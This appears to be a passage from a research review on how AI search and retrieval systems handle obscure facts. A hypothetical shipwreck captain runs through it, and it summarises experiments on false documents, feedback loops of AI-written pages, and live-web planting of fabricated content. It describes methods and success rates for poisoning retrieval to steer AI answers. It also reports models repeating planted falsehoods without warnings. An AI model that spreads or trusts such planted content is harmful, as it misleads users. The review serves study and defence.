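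*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) found a more general solution. It combined DPR with a second dense retriever trained to imitate word matching. The combination scored 73.6% on EntityQuestions without training on that dataset, against 56.6% for a version of DPR alone and 70.8% for BM25. Dense retrieval therefore doesn't have to fail on rare names. DPR dates from 2020, and many current systems combine dense retrieval with word matching, so DPR's score of 49.7% is a poor guide to how AI search would handle the *Hester Vane*.

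Search performance also depends on whether the subject or the fact is obscure. Maekawa and colleagues separated the two in WiTQA, a collection of 14,837 questions. They counted how often the opening sections of Wikipedia articles mentioned each subject, and how often they mentioned it together with the kind of fact in question, such as where someone studied. BM25, a keyword search method, did worst on rare facts about often-mentioned subjects. The first passage it returned contained the answer less than 60% of the time, a lower rate than for rare facts about rarely mentioned subjects.

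This is evidence against the idea that obscure subjects are always harder to find. A page about the first mate of a famous ship has to compete with every other page about that ship, while hardly any pages contain the words "Hester Vane". By this measure, Captain Tull should be easier to find than the famous ship's first mate. But this advantage lasts only while the name is rare. Once several websites publish articles about Captain Garrick, the newspaper also has to compete with other pages about the *Hester Vane*.

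An obscure original is also more likely to be missing from the pool. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, built a pool from about 2% of English Wikipedia. It contained the answer's words for 756 of 1,000 questions from two standard collections, but no retriever found a passage with the answer to any of 500 long-tail questions from PopQA. The pool was artificially small, but the result illustrates how obscurity leads to void filling. Common answers appear on so many pages that even a small sample will often include one of those pages, while a fact with a single original is lost if that page is left out.

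### ARGUS and retrieval blind spots

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, tested newer dense retrievers for blind spots, which are subjects that a retriever keeps missing even when they are relevant. They gave each subject a Retrieval Probability Score. To score a church, for example, they would take a topic that Wikidata links to it, such as Romanesque architecture, and use the first paragraph of that topic's Wikipedia article as the query. The retriever would then rank the first paragraph about the church against 799 paragraphs on subjects with no direct link to the query. The church's score is the fraction of such queries for which its paragraph ranks in the top 50.

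A random ranking would average about 0.06, and Contriever averaged about 0.11. The task is much harder than finding a page about a named subject, so the low score is less alarming than it looks. Someone who asks about the *Hester Vane* gives the ship's name, but someone reading about Romanesque architecture may not be looking for one particular church. Taghavi and colleagues connect the low scores to the long tail of little-known subjects, but the score measures how easily a retriever finds a subject, not how well known it is. The test also leaves out the most obscure subjects, because each one needed its own English Wikipedia page.

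For each of eight retrievers, a simple model predicted the scores from the subjects' vectors alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78. The operator of a search system could therefore identify likely blind spots before anyone searches. The study's remedy, ARGUS, predicts a score for each name in a document and flags those below 0.3. For each flagged name, it looks up two Wikipedia opening paragraphs, attaches each to a separate copy of the document, and adds the copies to the index alongside the original. In another version, a language model writes short explanations into a single copy.

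On three collections of difficult search tasks, attaching paragraphs improved the average ranking score by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. One of the largest gains was for the retriever BGE-M3, whose score for its top ten results on the collection ImpliRet rose from 21.1 to 36.1. It is less clear that the gains came from choosing the right names, because on one collection ARGUS flagged 95% of the names it found for BGE-M3, so it treated nearly all of them. The study also reports two different scores, 20.3 and 25.5, for what appears to be the same BGE-M3 setup.

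ARGUS wouldn't help much with the *Hester Vane*, because Wikipedia has no article about the ship. The lookup would return paragraphs about other people and things called Hester or Vane. If someone later wrote a Wikipedia article based on the false websites, ARGUS could attach Captain Garrick's name to a copy of the 1891 newspaper report.

### Whether the model resists a false page

Even if a false page reaches the model, the model might reject it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document in which the researchers had changed the correct answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. They also tested the models with the unaltered documents.

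The first column below covers cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The second covers the reverse.

| Model | Followed the false document | Followed the correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

According to the paper's summary, models gave up correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. All six models are now out of date, and they differed enough from each other that current models could behave quite differently.

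The second column may be more relevant to obscure facts. A model that doesn't know who commanded the *Hester Vane* has no obvious way to tell a correct document from a plausible false one, so it might accept a document naming Captain Garrick about as often as these models accepted correct documents. But the gap between the columns probably exaggerates how much knowledge protects a model, because the false documents included absurd values that were easy to reject.

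Models followed a false document less often when its value was further from the truth. One question asked for the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov, which was Simferopol. GPT-4o's own guess was Kharkiv. It answered Sevastopol when a document named that city, which is also in Crimea, but Simferopol when the document said "Simpsonsopolis", perhaps because the absurd name resembled the real one. When the answer was a year, the researchers changed it by a decade or more, so the test included no change as subtle as moving a shipwreck from 1891 to 1893.

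Wu and colleagues also found that models followed a document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. They measured this in the three models that report word probabilities. For every 10-point increase in the probability of the model's own answer, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject area. This is a correlation, and relying on a document when unsure is usually sensible, becoming a weakness only when the document is false. The relationship was stronger when the prompt told the model to use its own judgment, so a company's instructions to its model could also change the result.

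When the researchers added four similar documents to the false one, the share of cases in which GPT-4o followed the false value fell from 58% to 38%, and for Claude Opus it fell from 29% to 24%. But these models already knew the right answer and could fall back on it, which a model probably couldn't do for the *Hester Vane*.

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy with the same limitation. It compares the model's confidence in the answers it gives with and without the document, adjusts for documents' tendency to raise confidence, and keeps the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, although it also rejected correct documents more often. The method works when the model's own answer is worth keeping, but for an obscure fact that answer is usually a guess.

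Small models often give wrong answers after retrieval, even to questions they can answer correctly from memory. Pandey tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on ordinary retrieved passages, with no false pages inserted. The largest model got 51% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory wrong when given these passages. The figure was 42% when the passage contained the words of the correct answer. Some of those passages may have matched only by coincidence, and the strict scoring marked correct answers as wrong if they were worded differently. Both problems would make the losses look larger than they were.

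### Obscurity and falsehood together

The claim that plausible changes to obscure facts are especially dangerous is an inference from separate results. PopQA, EntityQuestions and RiDiC vary how well known a subject is, but they don't insert false pages. ClashEval inserts false values and measures the model's confidence, but it doesn't sort its questions by popularity, even though they range from the Olympic 100-metre record to a census of an Iranian village with eight families.

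The weakest part of the inference is the assumption that models have low confidence in their answers about obscure facts. In PopQA, the correlation between a subject's popularity and whether GPT-3 answered correctly was only about 0.4, so models get some obscure facts right and some famous ones wrong. A model can also be confident and wrong, but in ClashEval, models given a correct document kept their own wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time. This suggests that a model that hasn't learned a fact will usually repeat whichever account it is given, including the true one. If so, the answer about the *Hester Vane* depends mostly on whether the search gives the model the newspaper or the Garrick articles.

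An experiment could test the combined claim by taking questions from across PopQA's range of popularity and making ClashEval's smaller changes to the pages that answer them. Famous facts also appear on more true pages, so the experimenter would need to give every question the same number of true and false pages. If false pages still changed more of the correct answers about obscure subjects, crowding couldn't be the reason, and the most likely explanation would be the model's lack of knowledge.

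## Simulations of a web filling with AI-written pages

Most of the experiments so far added documents only once. On the web the process can repeat, because someone can publish an AI answer as an article, which a search system can then retrieve and use in a later answer. Three simulations added AI text to a pool of documents over many rounds. Human-written pages lost their places in the search results and answers grew more alike, but the simulations provided much less evidence that correct answers disappeared.

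### Feeding answers back into the pool

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the three. It started with a pool of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard collections (NQ, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQ). Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each wrote a background document of about 100 words on every question from memory, which added 4,000 texts to the pool. Then, in each of ten rounds, every model read the top five results for a question and wrote a new document that answered it. The researchers removed phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the new documents and added them to the pool before the next round.

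Retrieval counted as successful if at least one of the top five texts contained the correct answer, whether a person or a model had written it. By this measure, adding the first AI texts mostly improved retrieval. BM25's success rate on TriviaQA rose from 62.5% to 82.0%, probably because the models could answer many of the questions and wrote short texts that stated the answers directly. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, BM25 rose only from 35.5% to 41.5%, and the dense retriever BGE fell from 72.0% to 70.0%. That fall amounts to four questions and could be chance, but a smaller benefit is to be expected on obscure subjects, because a model that can't supply the answer may still add a page that takes one of the top five places.

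The improvement didn't last, and the average success rate fell by 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA between the first round and the tenth. AI text began displacing human text immediately. With only five AI texts per question in the pool, AI text made up 65% to 86% of the top five results for the three dense retrievers, depending on the retriever and collection, and 20% to 58% for BM25. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four collections.

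The design made that last result likely, because by the tenth round the models had written about 50 texts on each question, enough to fill the top 50 without any human text. The first-round figures are more relevant to an obscure subject, since nobody is likely to publish 50 articles about the *Hester Vane*. Five articles are plausible, and in this simulation five texts took about four of BGE's top five places.

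BM25 delayed the loss of human text from the top results but did not prevent it. Chen and colleagues also ran a BM25 simulation in which stronger models gradually replaced weaker ones, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-3.5. On NQ, human text fell from 77.7% of the top five results to 5.8%. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top 20 fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, but the accuracy of the models' answers rose from 29.5% to 33.7% as the models improved.

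### Accurate and misleading articles

The texts in that simulation were a mixture of right and wrong. Yu and colleagues tested two sets of AI text separately and found a large difference between them. They collected ten web pages through Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions, then added one AI text per question in each of 20 rounds, raising AI text from 0% to 67% of the pool. One series added the search-optimized articles described earlier, and the other added the misleading texts. GPT-5-nano wrote the texts, answered the questions and was one of the two rankers. The larger GPT-5-mini judged the answers. These are the results after 20 rounds.

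| Texts added | Ranker | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Search-optimized | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Search-optimized | Language model | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

If every ordering of the 30 pages were equally likely, AI text would fill 67% of the top ten, leaving about three originals. With the search-optimized articles, about two remained. Most of the loss therefore comes from crowding, and the rankers' bias toward these articles accounts for the rest. The bias was clearer after ten rounds, when there were as many originals as AI articles. AI articles then filled 68% of BM25's top ten and 76% of the language model's.

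The misleading texts took only about two of BM25's top ten places, where a random ordering would have given them nearly seven, and the answering model hardly ever cited them. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' description of BM25 as critically vulnerable to such texts. Accuracy did fall by 2.6 points with BM25, so the texts may have done some harm without being cited, either by influencing the answers or by pushing out useful pages.

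This result is less encouraging for the *Hester Vane* than it looks, because the language-model ranker probably didn't reject the misleading texts for being false. The judge had rated more than a third of those texts correct, and only about half of the original pages, so a ranker that detected false pages would have let many of the misleading texts through and rejected many of the originals. This ranker rejected almost every misleading text and kept the originals, so it must have responded mainly to something else.

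A likely explanation is that only the search-optimized articles drew on the original pages and their keywords. The misleading texts began as clickbait drafts and weren't near-duplicates of anything. Neither series tested an article that combined an original page's keywords with false details, such as one that copied the newspaper's account of the wreck and changed only the date and the captain.

Another test in *Spiral of Silence* suggests that false texts can rank well when they address the question directly. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent plausible wrong answers to each question, chose one at random, and had the five models write documents supporting it. These documents replaced the texts the models had written from memory for the first round. The table shows each set's share of the top five results, with the range across the four collections.

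| Retriever | Texts written from memory | Texts supporting a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 20–58% | 18–47% |
| Contriever | 67–80% | 61–67% |
| LLM-Embedder | 65–75% | 66–74% |
| BGE | 81–86% | 49–63% |

BGE ranked the false set much lower, but LLM-Embedder, another dense retriever, ranked the two sets about equally. On PopQA, BM25 gave the false set about twice as many places as the other set, 47% against 24%. The labels are imprecise because the models often failed to follow the instruction. Depending on the collection, only 48% to 64% of the false set clearly supported the chosen wrong answer, and 6% to 16% supported the correct one. The instructions also banned any word from the correct answer, which alone could have affected the ranking.

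Even so, five texts meant to mislead took between half and three quarters of the dense retrievers' top five places, while twenty took almost none of the top ten in Yu and colleagues' test with a language-model ranker. Yu and colleagues didn't test a dense retriever, and their twenty texts had to outrank pages that Google had already placed at the top for the same question. Their texts did rank poorly, but this seems to reflect how they were made more than how search treats false pages in general.

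### One answer in place of many

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith measured whether a model keeps giving varied answers once it retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. They used 1,019 open-ended questions, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" and "How can I improve my personal branding?" The starting references were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for those questions in January 2026.

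In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its references. It then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, having been told not to change the answer. In two versions, the new articles replaced the old references, either all at once or one per round, so the model was certain to read its own work. The search version ran for up to 30 rounds. Each round added one article to a pool that still contained the originals, and a retriever chose the ten most relevant chunks of text for the model to read. This version is more realistic because the new articles had to compete with the originals to be read.

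Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things, and any other question as collapsed when all the pairs of answers they checked were paraphrases of each other. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. In the search version, 754 of 1,002 simulations (75%) collapsed. In that version's largest group, 742 questions for GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 7% before the first new article to 74% at the end. Collapse did not occur in a control with no added articles, so randomness can't explain the change. Simulations with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed, but Druck and Smith tested those models only in the version that replaced one reference per round.

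In a comparison on 101 questions, replacing a single reference collapsed 23% of the questions by the next round, while replacing every reference collapsed 29%. When the single replacement article competed with complete original pages, its citation rate was 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for originals that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% for human-written ones. The preference was therefore for the model's own answer rather than for AI text in general.

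The new articles also answered the questions more directly, which might have explained the difference. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every reference and compared only those with top marks for directness, organization and relevance. The model's own articles still had a rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for the originals. Druck and Smith suggest that models favor their own work, but their results can't separate the effect of writing style from that of content. A new article also summarizes what the model had just concluded from much the same references, so it may be the only page that contains the whole answer. It would help to test the model with an article in its own style that gives a different answer, and with another model's article that gives the same answer.

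If the preference extends to facts, a model that once guessed "Captain Garrick" when asked about the *Hester Vane* might later find an article based on its guess and trust it more than the newspaper. But Druck and Smith left out factual questions, because answers to them should be identical. Ten correct answers would all name Captain Tull, so they would count as collapsed from the start. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) makes the same point about asking who won the Super Bowl.

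The simulations can show how a subject disappears from a list. After five rounds of replacing references one at a time, GPT-5.2's answers about the best Twitch streamers all named the same people. Many of the first answers had mentioned "Ninja", but none did now, while "xQc" had risen from half of the answers to all of them. Names that few of the first answers included vanished most often, but even names in all ten first answers vanished about 7% to 10% of the time. *Half-Life* was in every first answer about the best video games, but in none by the tenth round of the version that replaced all references. Chance played a large part in which names remained, since nine runs of the Twitch question ended with nine different sets of names.

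An obscure subject could disappear this way even if no one publishes a false statement. Suppose someone asks which shipwrecks are worth reading about on a stretch of coast, and two answers in ten mention the *Hester Vane*. If the next article is based on one of the other eight, the wreck has one less page to support it. Druck and Smith also found that questions with more varied first answers were somewhat less likely to collapse, so a question that brings up many wrecks may be safer than one that brings up a few.

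Smith runs Graphite, which describes itself in *AI Search Collapse*, its own version of the study, as a "research-driven growth agency". Axios reports that it advises companies on their visibility in AI search. A finding that one article can change what an AI system recommends is useful to such a business. However, Druck and Smith published their raw data, included a control and rejected several settings that made collapse faster. A more serious limitation than the commercial interest is that the model's own articles were the only new pages in the simulation.

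### Lost pages, lost variety and lost facts

The evidence for lost pages is strong within these pools. Yu and colleagues' simulation measures the loss most clearly because originals held every top-ten place at the start. The search results became less varied, as did the answers. In the version of *Spiral of Silence* with gradually stronger models, the top five texts on NQ became much the same, and a score for how many three-word phrases they shared rose from 27.5 to 78.2 out of 100.

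The effect on facts is harder to assess, because overall accuracy barely changed in either simulation that measured it. Chen and colleagues separated the questions that the models answered correctly from those they answered wrongly. In early rounds, both groups had a mixture of texts with and without the correct answer. By the tenth round, the top five for correctly answered questions almost always contained the correct answer, while those for wrongly answered questions almost never did.

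Retrieval could get worse while answers stayed equally accurate because the pages that disappeared were mostly correct pages on questions the models already got wrong. The models' wrong answers had entered the pool and pushed those pages down. This is rank displacement by unintentional errors, and it is the closest any of the three simulations comes to the *Hester Vane* case. The models had often failed to use the correct pages even when they were available, so losing them had little effect on measured accuracy. But a user who checked the sources would no longer find the right answer, and neither would a better model that could have used it.

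Individual answers also mostly stopped changing. Between the first and second rounds, many went from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right, but later fewer than 1% changed per round. A mistake that survived the early rounds was therefore likely to remain.

The deliberately false texts did change the answers. On NQ and PopQA, the models gave the chosen wrong answer more often than the correct one, and this lasted through the later rounds, though the number of correct answers recovered slightly. The false texts for these two datasets were the ones that most often supported the chosen wrong answer, so the models may have erred there because they read more false claims, rather than because PopQA's subjects are obscure.

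*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about obscurity from a different kind of loop, in which AI agents answer from a store of notes and write their conclusions back into it. The store begins with some false notes, and nothing is ever deleted. In a test with 36 real facts from Wikidata, when every note the models retrieved supported a falsehood, they repeated it 71% of the time for the third of the facts least familiar to the models and 41% of the time for the most familiar third. Errors about less familiar facts were therefore more likely to return to the store and influence later answers.

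The stores also tended to end up either mostly false or mostly clean. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false notes, only 3.6% ended in between. An average across such runs describes hardly any of them, which is a reason to be careful with the stable averages in the web simulations. But the agents drew their notes at random, and when the researchers ranked notes by similarity instead, the rate of mostly false outcomes changed by 50 percentage points. The size of the effect therefore can't be applied to web search.

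### What the closed pools leave out

All three web simulations add only AI text to the pool, so its share has to rise. The results can't show what would happen if people also kept publishing. Druck and Smith acknowledge this and say that simulating other new pages would have required many more assumptions.

The pools also lack most of what a search engine uses to judge a website. The added pages have no links from other sites and no history, and they don't have to pass a spam filter before they enter the pool. In *RAG Collapse*, the model doesn't see web addresses, so a library's scan and an anonymous blog would look equally reliable. Real search engines could exclude many of the added pages, but some signals could also hurt an obscure original, since a scanned newspaper page that nobody links to may have little reputation of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they keep improving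 their systems, but in the statements Axios published, neither company explained how its systems handle such pages.

*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models how answers to a new question spread as people post them, search engines index them, AI systems repeat them and other people copy them back onto the web. An average of one new human answer arrives per day, and pages last 100 days on average. There are two good answers, with qualities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a bad one with a quality of 0.1.

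Every time an answer could be copied or indexed, its chance of getting through depends on its quality and on how carefully people or software check it. The formula adds a carelessness value *C* to each answer's quality and divides by the total for all three:

(*q* + *C*) / (sum of all three values of *q* + *C*).

With fairly careful checking (*C* = 0.1), the bad answer gets through 15% of the time and the best one 46%. With careless checking (*C* = 1), the figures are 28% and 38%, so quality makes much less difference.

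Garetto and colleagues compared three situations. When people mostly used ordinary search and checked what they copied, adding some AI use produced slightly better results than no AI, because people copied good answers more often than bad ones. When people used AI ten times as much as search and checked less, the share of bad answers in the copied material was about ten times as large, though still fairly low. In this situation people also reused AI answers more often and answers entered the training data faster, so the tenfold increase can't be attributed to careless checking alone. The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them.

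Chance mattered most early on, when only a few pages existed and a bad answer could get ahead before good ones arrived. A system that declined to answer until it had more material reduced this risk but left more questions unanswered.

The model's results are more hopeful than those of the closed pools because it assumes that people and search engines can recognize quality at least some of the time. That is reasonable for a programming question, where a bad answer fails when someone tries it. But for the *Hester Vane*, "Amos Tull" and "William Garrick" look equally plausible, so even a careful reader might copy either one. People also keep posting new answers about a current event because they saw it or can investigate it, but nobody alive saw the 1891 wreck. A new page will name Captain Tull only if its author has read the newspaper report or something based on it.

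## Invented and altered content planted on the live web

On the live web, unlike in the simulated pools, a search engine has to return a planted page before a model can read it, so experiments there come closer to what users get. Most researchers invent the subject as well as the page, to avoid misleading anyone. Their experiments can therefore show displacement only to the extent that the planted page had true content to compete with.

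### Pages with no rival

Guerra and colleagues wrote 56 false claims on subjects ChatGPT could find little or nothing about, and published each on its own web page. The claims were meant to be harmless; one was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The researchers then asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones (neutral, excited and skeptical) and got 504 answers.

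The planted page appeared in 156 of the answers (31%). In 144 of those, the model used the page's content and linked to it. The rate depended mostly on where the page was.

| Site that hosted the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, indexed by Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

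Each row covers a different set of claims, so some of the variation between rows may come from the claims themselves. The zeros are still informative. Fifteen pages had no competition, and none appeared in any of 135 answers, presumably because no search engine had found them. A true page would have the same problem if, for example, the library put its scan of the *Hester Vane* report on a new site that nobody links to. The report could be the only account of the wreck on the web and still never reach a model.

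A planted page also counts as a success when an answer cites it but adds that no other source supports it, so a success doesn't always mean the answer presented the invention as fact. Guerra and colleagues found some kind of warning in 26.8% of the 149 answers that used or cited a page. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the invention without any sign of doubt. Answers to skeptical questions included a warning 41% of the time, compared with 16% for neutral questions. The question's tone had no clear effect on whether the page appeared.

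Wording that repeated the false account had more effect. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question, the page appeared in 38% to 39% of answers from each model, up from 29% to 32%. Similarly, if a user has heard of Captain Garrick and puts that name in the question, the false articles would probably be more likely to appear in the answer.

Almost all of this is void filling, but a few of the subjects had true content nearby. One page used "dual-proof login" as a new name for two-factor authentication, which thousands of real pages explain. Another gave a new meaning to "heart balm actions", an old term for lawsuits over emotional harm. Pages that renamed a familiar concept appeared slightly less often than average, which would be expected if real pages compete with them, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The study recorded only whether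 the planted page appeared, not whether an answer left out the real meaning of a term.

The one test against heavily covered news attached a nonsensical claim about a nail company to the Epstein files. With one page, three models and three tones, it produced nine answers, and the false claim succeeded in one of them (11.1%, compared with 31% overall). This difference doesn't establish that true coverage protects against false pages, because the test used only one page and the thousands of articles about the Epstein files don't cover the nail company. Guerra and colleagues say that a fair comparison with well-covered subjects would need a separate experiment that keeps the topic as constant as possible.

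In the best-known case of void filling, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg in 2024 invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers share papers before peer review. Within weeks, major AI systems were describing the condition as real, according to a *Nature* article quoted by Mind Matters.

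The papers were full of clues that they were fake. One thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", and the text stated that "this entire paper is made up". Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* treats this as the most worrying part, since the systems repeated information that was obviously wrong. This suggests that they weren't assessing the source as a whole. The episode shows that AI systems can repeat planted fabrications, but not how often they do, and no true account of bixonimania existed for the papers to displace.

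The hoax then reached a peer-reviewed journal, which is more relevant to obscure facts. Three researchers in India cited the fake papers as genuine in an article in *Cureus*, which later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Before the retraction, anyone who checked the preprints against other sources could have found what looked like independent support. News coverage of the hoax has since supplied the accurate pages that were missing. An error about the captain of the *Hester Vane* is unlikely to be corrected that way, because nobody would write a news story about it.

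### Subjects that people already discuss

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested ten AI search systems in April 2026. Four were the search products of ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Grok, and six were Chinese, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen. The researchers published 27 articles on three topics. Two of the topics were invented, an engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol and a keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the articles added an invented statistic from a firm that doesn't exist. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer even if the answer didn't link to it.

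The percentages below count only the answers a system gave from the day it first cited one of the articles.

| Topic | Systems that ever cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated its details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates leave out every system that never cited an article and every day before the first citation. Over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated its details. If the three topics had roughly equal numbers of answers, the citation rates for the full week were about 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate. The topics rank in the same order, but the concept's lead is larger.

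The evidence that existing pages protect a subject is mixed. On Wenxin and Perplexity, the only two systems that cited articles on both the concept and the debate, the rate fell from 64% for the concept to 13% for the debate and from 37% to 11%, respectively. But the keyboard was just as fictitious as the concept, and its details hardly ever got into an answer, probably because the questions asked which keyboard to buy and there are plenty of real keyboards to recommend. So the amount of competition depends on the question as well as the subject. Qwen also showed the opposite pattern, citing articles on the keyboard and the debate but never on the concept. Because the study had only one topic of each kind, the researchers seem right not to attribute the differences to any single cause.

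A question about the *Hester Vane* is more like one about the Cactus Gravity Protocol than like either of the others, because both are about subjects that few pages mention, and only those pages contain the answers.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more inventions, among them a toy, a bookstore and a theme park. Systems cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated their details in 28.8%, this time counting every answer from the first day. The rate for individual topics reached 58%, and only an aroma storage box, whose name the systems apparently misread, had a rate of 0%. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a nonexistent imaging technique, and Doubao cited one of the firm's posts within an hour. All of these inventions were on topics with no existing information to displace.

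After eleven days, the researchers deleted all 27 articles and kept querying the search systems. Citations fell but didn't stop, and Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept four days later. This delay matters for any future test of displacement, because an experimenter who deleted the Garrick articles and asked again would have to wait until the search systems had registered the deletion, and other pages could change in the meantime.

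### Two versions of the same place

Another experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested conflicting accounts of five real but little-visited travel destinations, which are about as close as the study comes to obscure facts. For each place, the researchers wrote two articles with the same structure and length. For example, one might describe the place as cheap and photogenic, and the other as expensive and polluted. They published one article on a site that AI search systems often cite and the other on a site those systems rarely or never cite.

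The article on the often-cited site appeared first in all five pairs. The researchers then added more copies of the losing version to see how many it needed to appear in an answer. In the best case, it first appeared after 20 posts. In the worst case, 40 posts on a self-hosted site had produced no citation after a week.

This doesn't contradict the counting formula, which covers only pages that the system could retrieve. Forty posts on a site that a search engine ignores may add nothing to the pool. In a separate test on an often-cited site, extra posts did help, with citations rising from 24 for a topic with one post to 128 for a topic with 20. However, each number of posts had its own invented topic, so differences between the topics could explain some of the increase.

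For the *Hester Vane*, the result suggests that a dozen Garrick articles on obscure blogs might do little harm, while a single one on a popular publishing site could beat a newspaper scan on a small library's website, regardless of which account was accurate.

The experiment still doesn't demonstrate displacement. The researchers wrote both versions and included details only so they could trace them, so neither version was a true original. They published both at the same time, so neither was established before the other. And they measured when each version first appeared, not whether answers that used one left out the other. The pairing is also flawed. The study describes the assignment of favorable and unfavorable versions as counterbalanced, but in its printed summaries, the favorable version went to the often-cited site all five times. Systems may simply have been more likely to use upbeat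 travel articles, though that tendency would have to be very strong to outweigh 40 posts.

### An official page against a more detailed story

The software company Ahrefs ran a test in which one of the conflicting accounts claimed to be official. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, describes inventing Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and giving it a website. Ahrefs sells tools that track how AI systems describe a brand, and the article recommends one of them, so the company benefits if readers find the results alarming.

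Makosiewicz put 56 questions to eight AI products, first when only the company's website existed and again after adding an official FAQ and three false accounts at the same time. In the FAQ, published on its site, the company denied various rumors and declined to give figures. The false accounts, posted on a blog, Reddit and the publishing site Medium, contradicted the FAQ and each other. The Medium article was presented as an investigation. It debunked some of the false claims in the other two accounts and then added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

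Five products (Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot) followed the Medium article over the official page. Gemini and AI Mode had often refused to accept that the company was real before the second round. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 cited the official page in 84% of their answers and repeated false details in fewer than 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used the pages and kept replying that the brand didn't exist. Makosiewicz calls Perplexity "fully manipulated", but also reports that only 37% to 39% of Perplexity's and Gemini's answers contained planted falsehoods.

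Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that a company existing only as a new website has no more standing than the three accounts contradicting it. The official page was true only because Makosiewicz had decided it was. According to PPC Land's summary, Montti also pointed out that 49 of the 56 questions were leading. One asked for the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights, which assumes that the company makes them and that some are defective. The false accounts answered questions like these, while on the official page the company mostly said it didn't disclose such things.

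The second objection matters more to the question of displacement. If the official page withholds the founder's name, a model that names Jennifer Lawson has filled a gap. A false account could have displaced a true one only where the official page made a definite statement, such as that the company had never been sold. The published results don't separate these questions from the ones the official page left unanswered, and they don't show whether the five misled products had retrieved that page. Because the page went up together with the false accounts, there was also no earlier round in which the products had relied on it.

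The *Hester Vane* report competes better with a fabrication than the Xarumei page does because it gives a name and a date. Like that page, though, it can't answer questions its writer didn't anticipate. If a user asks how many people drowned and the 1891 report only implies that nobody did, an article with an invented death toll answers the question more directly.

Like the CorruptRAG texts, the Medium article dismissed competing accounts, and some of what it dismissed was false. These dismissals may explain its success, but so may its many specific details, and one such article isn't enough to tell which mattered.

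### Altered copies of real datasets

In all of these tests, either the researchers had written every version or the subject had no true account. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) instead made altered copies of existing scientific datasets on five topics, then let AI research agents search for data while the originals stayed available on public sites. To avoid misleading anyone, they kept the copies in private repositories and modified the agents' search tool to list them alongside public datasets.

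One original came from a study of people who used generative AI for one task and then had to do the next without it. The study found that they performed better with AI but were less motivated afterwards. The motivation scores were higher in one altered copy and lower in another. A description that came with the copies criticized the original's methods and claimed improvements that nobody had made.

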